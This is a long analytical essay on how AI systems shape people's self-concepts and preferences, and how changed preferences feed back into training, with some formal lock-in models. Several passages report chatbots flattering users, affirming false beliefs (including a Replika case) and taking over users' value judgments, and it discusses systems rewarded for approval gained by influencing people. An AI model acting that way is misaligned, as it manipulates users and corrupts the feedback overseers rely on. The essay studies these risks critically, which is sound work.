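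Software also classifies people. Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, gives the example of Spotify, which assigns users a "listening personality" such as the Connoisseur or the Early Adopter. Someone who likes being an Early Adopter may start looking for new bands, which gives Spotify more evidence for the label. Osler also worries that by showing someone more and more pottery videos, TikTok can turn a passing interest into part of who she thinks she is. These feedback loops only affect people who take the label seriously, and many probably share their listening personality as a joke.

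### Two responses to a machine that seems human

AI can also affect how people see themselves by giving them something to compare themselves with, even when it doesn't describe them. People may come to see humans as more like machines (assimilation) or redefine the human as whatever machines lack (contrast).

In December 2022, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Critics had used "stochastic parrot" to describe a language model that strings words together without understanding them. Altman's post is an example of assimilation because it likens people to AI. Someone who replied that people, unlike language models, fall in love would be responding with contrast.

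In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described his shock that some psychiatrists expected such programs to treat patients. He wondered how they understood their own work if such a simple parody seemed to capture it. He thought they could mistake ELIZA for a therapist because, even before it existed, they saw a therapist as someone who processes information and follows rules.

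In *The Second Self* (1984), Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology, described two ways people compared themselves with computers. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that young children judge whether something is alive by whether it moves. Turkle found that children playing with electronic toys argued about the toys' psychology instead. When one boy accused an electronic game of cheating at noughts and crosses, another child objected that you can't cheat without knowing that you are cheating. Many older children accepted that computers think, and said that people are different because they have feelings. Turkle suggested that people had once defined themselves by reason because they compared themselves with animals, and that computers were leading them to define themselves by emotion. But she also met programmers who described their own minds as programs. She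 relied on observation and interviews, so she couldn't show how the same children would have reasoned without the toys.

### When emotional machines make people seem less human

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested assimilation in five main experiments. They reasoned that an AI that seems to have emotions is similar enough to humans to influence how people think about humans in general. Because people still believe the AI has less of a mind than a human does, they expected it to lower people's estimate of humans, just as thinking of one corrupt politician makes people trust politicians less.

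Participants saw or read about an AI that seemed either emotional or less emotional. In the table, "dehumanization" is a rating from 1 to 7 of how much people in general lack qualities such as depth, warmth and self-restraint. "Humanness" runs from 0 for an object with no intelligence to 100 for a mature human.

| Participants | Emotional AI | Comparison | Result (emotional AI first) |
|---|---|---|---|
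| 195 | a robot dancing | the same robot doing parkour | more support for harsh working conditions, 3.04 against 2.64 out of 7 |
| 451 | a robot dancing | the same robot doing parkour | more dehumanization, 3.32 against 2.99 |
| 651 | a therapy program that responds to feelings | a medical diagnosis program, or one that analyses surveys | more dehumanization, 3.12 against 2.92 and 2.86 |
| 280 | an article saying AI understands emotions | an article saying it doesn't really | lower humanness of a stranger, 77.8 against 83.4 |
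| 331 | a customer service assistant that adapts to emotions | one that summarizes the customer's details | lower humanness of a human operator, 83.7 against 88.3 |

The harsh conditions in the first experiment included giving factory workers meal replacement shakes instead of meals and tracking warehouse workers' every movement with wristbands. In the last two experiments, participants also made choices with real money. In one, they read about working conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. Of those who had read about emotional AI, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. In the final experiment, 37% of those who had read about emotional AI gave their 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for customer service staff, compared with 50% of the others.

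In the fourth experiment, assimilation shrank the gap in rated humanness between AI and a stranger from 57 points to 37. About 14 of those 20 points came from higher ratings of AI, and the other 6 from lower ratings of people.

The comparison article may also explain that result. It told participants that AI can't feel emotions as people do, which may have reminded them of what is special about people. Every group in that experiment read about AI, so it's unclear whether one article lowered the ratings of humans or the other raised them. The third experiment is better evidence for assimilation. Compared with a dull survey program, the emotional program changed people's view of humans, but a clever diagnosis program did not.

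In the second experiment, assimilation turned into contrast among participants who read that the robot could also see infrared and X-rays. In that group, those who watched it dance dehumanized people less than those who watched it do parkour (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill argue that a machine with such abilities no longer seems to belong with humans, so people use it as a standard for comparison. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) concludes from this that companies should emphasize what is not human about their AI and tell customers when they are talking to a real person.

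The effects were small, and Kim and McGill measured them within a single session and asked participants only about other people. They speculate that the effect could extend to the self, so that employees who work alongside humanlike machines accept worse conditions. But they think people might also defend their own humanity more strongly than a stranger's. So the experiments don't show whether people who talk to a sympathetic assistant would begin to see themselves as machines.

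### What people call essential to being human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found evidence of contrast. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how they listed twenty human attributes, ten that AI seemed to share and ten that seemed distinctive of people. The shared attributes included using logic, using language and remembering things, while the distinctive ones included having a personality, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. Respondents rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

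Santoro and Monin had about 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rate how essential various attributes are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes, which Santoro and Monin call the AI effect. They ran further experiments to rule out other explanations, and in one of them, just telling people that AI was improving produced the effect.

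The researchers had also expected people to see the attributes that humans share with AI as less essential to being human, but this didn't happen. Participants considered logic just as essential as before, though no longer exclusive to humans. They gave more weight to what machines lack, but they didn't define being human by that alone.

If this carried over into daily life, it would work against norms that favor machine-like behavior. A woman who believes that relationships are what make people human has a reason to keep lunch with her sister even when she is busy. But people can call something essential to being human without giving it priority in their lives. They may also say different things to different audiences. Goergen and colleagues found that people stress their analytical side when an AI assesses them.

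The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Santoro and Monin asked which traits are essential to humans, while Kim and McGill asked how much of a mind people have. Someone could consider love the essence of humanity and still see a customer service worker as a little mechanical. The machines also differed. Participants in the AI effect experiments read about AI's advances in general, while Kim and McGill found that an AI that was merely clever did not lead people to dehumanize others. Assimilation seems to begin when a machine appears to have a trait that people consider distinctively human.

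Santoro and Monin note in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known. The researchers wonder whether people who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened by AI, and whether people will get used to its advances or keep finding new ways to set themselves apart from it.

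Some traits have probably come to seem less distinctively human since then. Personality was on the list of distinctive traits, but *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews research which found that users could accurately perceive how extraverted and agreeable GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seemed. Views about feelings have changed less. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities, and on average they considered ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated AI systems between inanimate objects and ants in their capacity to plan and act. But they did attribute some moral responsibility to machines, holding a self-driving Tesla as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee.

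Turkle's older children in the early 1980s said that feelings set people apart from machines, and most of these adults still did. People seem to accept that a machine has traits it can display, such as logic or a manner of speaking, sooner than traits it would have to experience. However, the survey didn't measure which traits people consider essential to being human. Repeating Santoro and Monin's experiments with a new survey of what AI can do would show whether people now place more value on a shorter list of distinctive traits or on a different list.

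### Becoming more like the chatbot

Rahman and colleagues say that conversations with AI can have effects beyond the task at hand, and they cite as evidence Li and colleagues' experiment on how people see their own personality.

Li and colleagues had people rate their own personality traits before and after a conversation with a chatbot running GPT-4o with its default personality. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal or non-personal topics, and had the chatbot fill in a personality questionnaire too. After personal conversations, participants' self-ratings moved closer to the chatbot's answers, and the shift was larger after longer conversations.

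Talking with other people has the same effect. Li and colleagues cite a study by Welker and colleagues in which two people's views of their own personalities became more alike after a single conversation. But when two people talk, each can influence the other, and everyone talks to different people, whereas a chatbot with a default personality shows the same traits in every conversation.

As a result, participants' descriptions of themselves also became more similar to one another. Rahman and colleagues did not find this convergence in people's rankings of values. Perhaps people are more willing to revise how outgoing they think they are than how much they care about family, or the two studies' designs may differ too much to compare their results.

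There are other possible explanations. The difference between personal and non-personal conversations is evidence against regression to the mean, which could look like convergence on a chatbot with moderate traits but should happen after both kinds of conversation. A explanation that is harder to rule out is that people describe themselves more favourably after talking about themselves to a friendly listener. If the chatbot also described itself favourably, they would seem to be copying it. Giving different participants chatbots with different personalities, including a gloomy one, would distinguish this from copying. The link with conversation length is also uncertain, because people who felt similar to the chatbot may have chosen to talk for longer.

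The more a participant's self-description moved towards the chatbot's, the more they enjoyed the conversation. If enjoyment makes people return, the people the chatbot influences most may also use it most.

A change in how people describe themselves can matter even if their character stays the same. Li and colleagues note that people who see themselves as highly extraverted are more likely to aim for careers that involve working with others, such as sales. Rahman and colleagues mention a related study in which people's confidence in their own judgment moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed, and stayed there when they later made decisions without it. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026), in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks*, expect people to carry habits from conversations with AI into their dealings with one another, though this is a hypothesis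 about society that experiments on individuals can't confirm.

### The mirror and the intercepted self

The philosopher Shannon Vallor brings several of these worries together in *The AI Mirror* (2024). She compares the output of language models, which are trained on records of what people have said and done, to a reflection. A chatbot can produce words of grief without grieving, much as a mirror shows a face without a body behind it. Vallor fears a form of assimilation in which people mistake the reflection for a second mind, and then conclude that their own minds are nothing more than what the mirror shows.

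Her second worry is that the records come from the past and represent some groups of people far better than others. Vallor draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that people have to make themselves by choosing who to become. If they leave these choices to systems that extend old patterns, they will find it harder to become anything new.

The comparison with a mirror fits some uses of AI better than others. Developers adjust their models after the initial training, so a chatbot's answers also reflect what a company wants it to be like. Unlike a mirror, a model can also combine its sources into a suggestion its user would never have thought of. For example, someone whose chatbot recommends joining a choir may change more than she would have on her own.

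*The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) focuses more on prediction. It starts from a relational view of the self, in which people become who they are through relations with parents, friends, colleagues, places and tools, rather than meeting the world with interests already fixed. An AI system intercepts this process when it anticipates what a person would do and acts first. The paper describes three areas where this can happen.

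- *What a person produces.* Someone who writes a letter makes many small choices, some without noticing, and her background shows in them. A generated letter tends towards an average.
- *The situations she acts in.* If an assistant reads her calendar and email and tells her when to leave for a meeting, she no longer has to piece the information together herself.
- *How she relates to herself.* A companion chatbot that predicts what will appeal to her can give her desires that her relations with other people would not have produced.

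They foresee two ways this could develop. In the first, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0", an assistant keeps serving the preferences it has already recorded, and the user finds it harder to notice that she wants something different. In the second, the system makes use of the fact that people change by continually trying new ways to hold their attention. They think a mixture may be the most profitable.

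One objection is that wealthy people have always had assistants who anticipate their wishes. Schiller and colleagues answer that a human assistant has a life and point of view of their own, while an AI assistant responds from within the user's perspective. They draw on Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that people come to know themselves partly by being seen from outside, sometimes with shame. For example, a secretary may show disapproval when asked to order a third bunch of apology flowers.

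This answer works best for companions and advisers. It is weaker for finding an address, because few people learn much about themselves from searching their inbox. Schiller and colleagues accept that skipping such steps could spare people distractions, and the woman might give more attention to the friend she is going to meet. They also recall that a king in Plato's *Phaedrus* fears people will become dependent on writing, which hardly anyone now regards as a threat to being human. Their argument identifies a way prediction could narrow a life. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to check whether people who delegate more meet fewer people, or change their tastes less, than similar people who delegate little.

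### What diaries, therapists and friends already do

The most natural reply to these worries is that people have always had help understanding themselves. They keep diaries, see therapists and talk to their families about their day. If a friend's suggestion can help a man recognize his envy, a chatbot's might too. He may even find it easier to hear from a chatbot, since it won't bring up his envy later.

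Osler gives several supporting examples. Women have used an app to record their symptoms, which helped them and their doctors identify endometriosis, a condition that doctors often miss. A depressed person may find it hard to believe that her depression will end, and her mood records can show her that earlier ones did. Lonely people may have nobody to listen to their account of themselves. Friends and relatives can also do harm, for instance when a family keeps bringing up someone's childhood mistake and makes it hard for her to see herself as an adult.

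Some users report that AI gives them words they recognize as their own. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined software that helps people reword negative thoughts. Users experienced the AI as a mirror, another self or a social actor, depending on how well its rewording matched their sense of who they are. A good match had to fit their values and feel attainable, not just agree with them. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025) tested chatbots modelled on their users. One participant had at times been more honest with the chatbot than with a therapist, but another could not feel "seen or heard" by something that was not a real person.

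Osler points out that one limit of comparing chatbots to diaries and friends is that a chatbot may have too much authority. People talk to it as if it were another person but trust it as if it were an impartial instrument, so they may accept its interpretation of their lives over their own, including any prejudices it learned from its training data. By contrast, a diary contains only the writer's own interpretation, and most people know their friends' biases.

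The user may also have too much control over the chatbot's picture of her, because she decides what to tell it and it tends to agree with her. By contrast, Osler's sister, who has known her for years, would confirm that Osler is bossy but question the claim that she is quiet. In an extreme case, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in 2021 at Windsor Castle, where he had gone to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed that he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot had reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis, so his case is weak evidence about ordinary users, but it shows that a chatbot that never objects can reinforce a person's false beliefs about himself.

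The two limits can also combine. A woman tells her chatbot only her side of a quarrel, it replies that she was brave to set a boundary, and she takes this as an outside opinion. Osler draws on Nguyen's work to explain why she might not look further: a sudden feeling of clarity is pleasant, and people tend to stop inquiring once they have it, whether or not they have understood anything.

Taylor's argument also complicates the claim that AI puts into words what people already felt. If a description partly shapes the feeling, the woman can't check it by asking whether it sounds right, because reading it may have made it sound right. She has better evidence that the description is accurate if it explains things she never told the chatbot, such as why she also avoids her aunt, and if she still accepts it after hearing her sister's version of the quarrel.

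## How users' changed preferences return to the model

Suppose the woman's assistant keeps proposing nine tasks for her Saturdays, and after some months she comes to like such days. She gives the latest plan a thumbs-up. The company that runs the assistant trains its next model on her rating and millions of others, treating them as evidence of what users want, even though the old model helped form her preference. The new model is then a little more likely to fill a Saturday.

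For this feedback loop to close, four things have to happen:

1. A model's answers favour some values over others.
2. The people who use it change their preferences in the same direction.
3. Their changed preferences enter the training data, through ratings or through what they write.
4. The next model favours those values more strongly.

### The evidence for each step

Tests of language models show that their answers favour some values over others, and that different models favour similar ones. There is good evidence that users adopt the opinions models express, but weaker evidence that they adopt the values. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift towards self-enhancement had mostly gone after one further task. Even a shift that brief could affect a training set, because people often rate an answer as soon as they have read it, when any shift is probably strongest. A developer could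 therefore record a preference that the user no longer has later that day.

What people write returns to the model more slowly. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. They found that people had begun to use words that language models overuse, even on religious podcasts. "Delve" and "meticulous" are typical examples. A developer who trains a new model on transcripts of these recordings is training it partly on an older model's vocabulary. It is uncertain whether values spread the same way, since people can adopt a word without changing what they care about.

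Training is designed to make a model produce the kinds of answers favoured in its data, so new models almost certainly pick up users' preferences in general. But none of the studies described here followed a single preference from the model's answer that changed it, through the user, into the training data and then into the next model's answers.

A faster loop can arise within a conversation, without any retraining. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which the person and the chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the influence came mainly from the person. Over time, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. These users were far from typical, but their logs are evidence that people and chatbots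 can influence each other.

### People who know that they are training an AI

People may also change their behaviour because they know an AI will learn from it. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

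In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in a later session. These participants rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) than the comparison group did, but no more of the fair ones. It made no difference whether an offer came from the AI or from a person.

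To test whether participants rejected unfair offers only to get better ones for themselves later, the researchers added a group to the second experiment, which had 336 people in total. People in this group knew that only others would face the AI they trained. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more than the comparison group.

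Participants in these experiments gave up little money when they rejected unfair offers. They received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them 15 cents at most. Unlike the comparison group, the people training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam on the screen, as a reminder that they were training it. Some of them may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched.

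*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game. The researchers invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. It is less clear whether these participants had internalized a stricter standard of fairness, because they may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier choices or may not have believed that the training had ended.

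Developers often treat people's choices as a record of what they would want even if they weren't training an AI. A developer who did so with these participants would overestimate how much people normally object to unfair offers. The results also show that the loop doesn't have to spread machine-like norms. The participants picked up a new habit while trying to teach the AI to be fair, not because of anything it said.

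### What users approve of

Most people who rate a chatbot's answer are probably not trying to teach it anything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what such people approve of, using conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They first measured how often a conversation could lead a user astray, in a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude models did the reading and looked for three kinds of risk:

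- *Distorted beliefs.* The assistant confirms something false or unknowable, for instance that a user's colleagues are conspiring against her.
- *Distorted value judgments.* The user leaves moral verdicts to the assistant, which tells him that his girlfriend is "toxic" and that he must leave her.
- *Distorted actions.* The user hands over decisions that depend on her values, and sends the break-up message the assistant has written, word for word.

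Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more frequent in personal matters. They occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Planning a weekend is a lifestyle matter, although a simple scheduling request carries little risk.

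These figures describe what could happen to users. Fewer conversations showed signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some users who had sent a message written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no such signs for value judgments, but they could see only one conversation at a time, and someone whose values had shifted might not know it.

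A separate sample included more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

One reading is that feedback rewards undue influence. For example, a man may enjoy hearing that his girlfriend is to blame, give the response a thumbs-up, and find out a week later how the advice has harmed him. If the developer trains on his rating, the next model will give more advice like this. Ratings of conversations in which harm had visibly occurred seem to support this reading. Users who had adopted a distorted belief, mostly without noticing, still gave higher ratings than average. Users who had acted or judged against their own values gave ratings well below average, but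 the researchers identified these cases partly by the users' regret, so their dissatisfaction is hardly surprising.

The other reading is that people want to defer. Someone who dreads writing to her landlord may be glad to let an assistant decide what to say, and still be glad a month later. Her thumbs-up then accurately reflects what she wants, and a developer who ignored it would be overruling her. Sharma and colleagues leave both readings open. Asking the same people again some weeks later, once they knew how the advice had turned out, would help decide between the two readings.

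Users rated whole conversations, and no one knows how they would have rated a more restrained answer to the same question. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this rise, but so could a growing willingness to confide in a chatbot or a change in who leaves ratings.

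### What written principles change

How much users' approval affects the next model depends on how the developer uses it. As Sharma and colleagues note, developers now often generate training examples from a document of written principles, though human feedback remains central. If those principles include helping users work out their own values, the model that judges answers against them can reject a flattering answer that the user would have preferred. Written principles therefore weaken the effect of users' ratings on the next model.

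One experiment suggests that the route is already weaker than the thumbs-up figures imply. Sharma and colleagues generated 360 prompts designed to make an assistant take over the user's judgment, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each. They then selected answers with a standard preference model, a model of human ratings that the developer had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by its scores barely changed the share of answers that took over the user's judgment, so the preference model neither amplified nor corrected the users' apparent taste for such answers. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the experiment could have missed a small effect in either direction.

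Written principles do much less to stop users' changed preferences from reaching the model through its training text. A new model still starts by learning from text that older models have partly influenced or produced. The model that judges answers was trained in the same way, so the standard it applies for respecting a user's values may be one that earlier models helped to spread. The people who write the principles also use AI, which may have changed their values too. Still, a change in users' tastes can't alter the principles until someone revises them, which gives the company a chance to notice the change.

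### One AI and a hundred users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how the loop could affect a whole population. It focuses on lock-in, a state in which a set of beliefs or values has become dominant and very hard to change.

The model has one AI and $N-1$ users, who all try to estimate the same unknown number. Suppose the users are parents who want to know how many hours of sleep a ten-year-old needs. In each round, the parents make imperfect observations, such as how tired their child looks at breakfast, and tell the AI what they now believe and how sure they are. The AI combines their reports and tells all the parents the result. The parents don't talk to one another.

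Two numbers describe trust. The AI's trust in each user, $\lambda_1$, is the fraction of the user's stated confidence that the AI takes into account, and $\lambda_2$ is the fraction of the AI's confidence that each user takes into account. A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means giving its view as much credit as one's own. Confidence here is the precision of an estimate, or 1 divided by its variance. If $p_t$ is the confidence that someone's own observations justify in round $t$, the confidence of the AI ($a_t$) and of each user ($u_t$) develops as follows:

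$$a_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+(N-1)\lambda_1 u_t,\qquad u_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+\lambda_2 a_t.$$

Putting the second equation into the first shows that the AI's confidence two rounds later contains its present confidence multiplied by $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. If this product is below 1, each trip round the loop returns less confidence than went in, and the echo fades. Above 1, each trip returns more. With 101 participants, a small difference in trust is enough to cross the threshold:

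| Trust in each direction | Product | What 100 units of confidence become after ten trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | 12 |
| 0.11 | 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21 | 673 |

The extra confidence is unjustified because it comes from counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the right answer is 10 hours, but the first observations happen to average 10.5. The AI announces 10.5. Each parent becomes more confident because they take this as independent support, although it includes their own report. The AI then treats their more confident reports as new evidence and announces 10.5 again, with more confidence.

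Meanwhile the parents keep observing their children, and the new observations point to 10. This evidence accumulates at a steady rate, but above the threshold the echo grows exponentially. Soon a thousand more breakfasts hardly change the estimate, which stays close to where it was when the echo began to outweigh the observations. When Qiu and colleagues ran the equations 15 times with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value every time. With a product of 0.9, its estimates moved towards the truth.

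In this result, "false" means only "not exactly right". Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but they do not prove that it ends up far from that number. Parents who were certain of 10.02 hours, for example, would be wrong in this sense, but their error would do their children no harm.

### Applying the model to values

The model assumes that a true number exists. There may be no true answer to how much of a weekend a person should spend resting, in which case a group can't lock in a false one. The group could still lose something, because the woman's boredom during her ninth task is a kind of observation about what suits her, and above the threshold such observations no longer affect her beliefs.

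The right answer may instead differ from person to person, in which case the model makes the loop look safer than it is. With both trust values at 0.09, their product is below the threshold and the group finds the truth. But in the long run the AI's confidence is about 53 times what one user's observations justify ($a\approx 10p/0.19$), so even after discounting it to 9%, users give the AI's answer about 83% of the weight in their own estimates. This is useful when everyone is estimating the same number, because the AI has pooled a hundred people's observations. But if each of those people had a different right balance of work and rest, the same weighting would pull them all towards the average, even without lock-in.

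Trust may also fall as groups grow. The threshold looks easy to cross with millions of users, because the product contains $N-1$. But Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Suppose the AI divides a fixed amount of trust among its users, so that $\lambda_1=1/(N-1)$. The product is then

$$(N-1)\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\lambda_2=\lambda_2,$$

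and it exceeds 1 only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves, however many of them there are. A system that averages its users' opinions would behave roughly like this. One that became surer of an answer with every user who endorsed it would not. Nobody has measured either trust value for a real chatbot, so it's unknown which side of the threshold today's systems are on.

People also have sources outside the loop, such as doctors, books and friends, and developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Qiu and colleagues accept that such forces work against lock-in but leave open how strong they are. In their equations, extra evidence that arrives at a steady rate can't prevent lock-in once the product is above 1. A loss of trust would help. A father whose daughter falls asleep at school may stop believing the AI about bedtimes, and if enough parents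 do the same, the product drops below 1. The proof of lock-in also covers trust that varies over time, but only if it varies slowly and the combined effect stays above the threshold.

A different model leads to a milder conclusion. In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, people start with one observation each and then repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI. Because they average, confidence can't run away. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close they come to the average of all the original observations. The AI's output $a_t$ follows the rule

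$$a_{t+1}=\rho a_t+(1-\rho)m_t,$$

where $m_t$ is a weighted average of people's current beliefs and a small $\rho$ means fast updating. An AI that updates fast keeps learning from beliefs it has only just influenced. It also amplifies the majority, whose members already hear one another's views more than anyone else's.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates too fast, essentially no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves learning across different social networks. If it updates slowly enough, some weightings do. In all the settings they considered, separate systems for particular topics or communities improved learning. The harm in their model therefore depends on how often a developer retrains the AI and how many kinds of people one system serves. But they too assume a single true answer, at least for each topic.

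### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had the language model GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions on a controversial question, and an authority they consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and took its views from the group. The four questions they used came from a Reddit debate forum. One was whether people will remember the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as having failed her own ideals because she didn't retire after her second cancer diagnosis.

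Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Ginsburg question, opinions began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Opinions on the other questions also ended near one extreme, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The mathematical model predicts the loss of variety, but not the extreme results. Averaging a group's opinions should leave the group near 0.5. The difference may come from the instructions, which described the authority as having expertise and required each simulated person to take an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. The same language model also played everyone, so its own leanings could have drawn the whole group to one side. A comparison run in which the authority ignored the group would show how much the feedback contributed. The simulated people also had no experiences between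 rounds that could have changed their minds.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and selected those related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. If the loop narrows people's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and its trend should turn downwards when the site switches to a GPT version trained on newer human data.

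| Comparison | Diversity of value-related concepts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, over the whole period | fell |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, over the whole period | rose |
| Trend at three switches to a new version | turned downwards each time |
| The most active 1% of users, after switches | fell, though possibly by chance (p = 0.07) |

The rise in diversity for GPT-3.5-turbo goes against the hypothesis. When the researchers included concepts of every kind, diversity fell for both models, but the results for GPT-3.5-turbo were again mixed on most other measures. The researchers suggest that users may learn to ask a chatbot about more things. In another analysis, diversity fell with use among heavy users and rose among light users, perhaps because people who get little out of a chatbot stop using it.

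The downward turns at the version switches are the strongest part of the evidence, because most other influences on what people ask would not change on exactly those dates. But besides having newer data, a new version may be better at some tasks or refuse different requests, and users may ask it different questions as a result. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't yet certain why diversity dropped.

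The measure also tracks the topics users raise rather than the positions they take, so a hundred people who asked about abortion from a hundred points of view would score as very uniform. People who shared the same opinions would score as diverse if they asked about different subjects. The WildChat results are therefore weak evidence of whether users' values became more alike.

Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to test the loop, because they can randomly assign users to different models. A company could train two versions of its next model, one with the past year's ratings and conversations and one without, and compare what the two groups of users ask for and approve of some months later. If that data carries preferences changed by earlier models back into the new one, users of the version trained on it should move further in the direction users were already moving.

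## Whether aligning AI with human preferences is circular

If an assistant changes what its user wants, it is harder to tell what her satisfaction shows, even if her ratings are never used to train the next model. Suppose that in January the woman rates a packed weekend 4 out of 10, and a loose one with a long lunch at her sister's 8. The assistant plans packed weekends all year, and by December she rates a packed weekend 8 and a loose one 5. An assistant that had switched to loose weekends in January would also have scored 8, without changing what she wanted.

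The argument that alignment is therefore circular has four steps:

1. An AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies her preferences.
2. The system helps to form her preferences.
3. So it can come to satisfy them by changing her, as well as by changing what it does.
4. So her satisfaction doesn't show that the system is aligned.

The argument doesn't work as it stands. If alignment just means satisfying preferences, then the assistant is aligned in December, however it got there. Step 4 follows only if we add the premise that changing a person to suit a system does not align the system with the person. Most people would accept that premise. A hotel that hypnotized its guests into liking cold soup, for example, would not have improved its food. But the added premise contradicts the first one, so anyone who accepts it has to amend the first, perhaps by counting only preferences that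 the system didn't produce.

The second premise is vague because "helps to form" covers any amount of influence. If the woman also started a demanding job in the spring, the assistant might account for only one point of the four-point rise in her rating. The experiments so far show AI systems changing opinions and momentary priorities, not lasting values.

### Four things "circular" can mean

People who call alignment circular may be making any of four charges. Each depends on different facts and has a different remedy.

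| Charge | What has to be true | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Approval no longer tests the system | The system affects the standard by which people judge it | Evidence that the system hasn't affected, such as how its advice turned out |
| The system gains from influencing people | Its objective rewards approval however it comes about, and influence is a way to get more of it | A different objective |
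| The target is not fixed | People's preferences change, for whatever reason | A rule about which of a person's preferences count |
| No preferences are free of influence | Every preference has causes outside the person | A way to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable influence |

One of these charges can be true while another is false. If the assistant fills in a template that nobody ever updates, it gains nothing from changing the woman's preferences, but her December rating is still a poor test of the assistant. If she came to like packed weekends entirely because of her new job, the preferences it should serve have changed, but her approval is a fair test of how well it serves her now.

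A remedy for one of these problems doesn't fix the others either. A developer could get a better test by asking people who have never used the assistant whether nine tasks make a sensible Saturday, but that wouldn't remove a reward for influence. Removing the reward wouldn't settle whether to plan for the woman as she was in January or as she is in December.

The forum essay *AI models inherently alter "human values"* argues for the last charge in the table with a story about YouTube. Gail likes archery, crafts and ukulele covers of video game music. An ideal recommendation system identifies exactly what appeals to Gail about each, and is set to serve those original interests permanently. Three months later, the videos have turned Gail's casual interest in archery into an obsession, and the ukulele covers have become annoying. The system can now either keep serving interests Gail no longer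 has, or follow new ones that it helped to produce. Recommending videos at random wouldn't avoid the problem, since Gail would still like some of them and lose interest in others.

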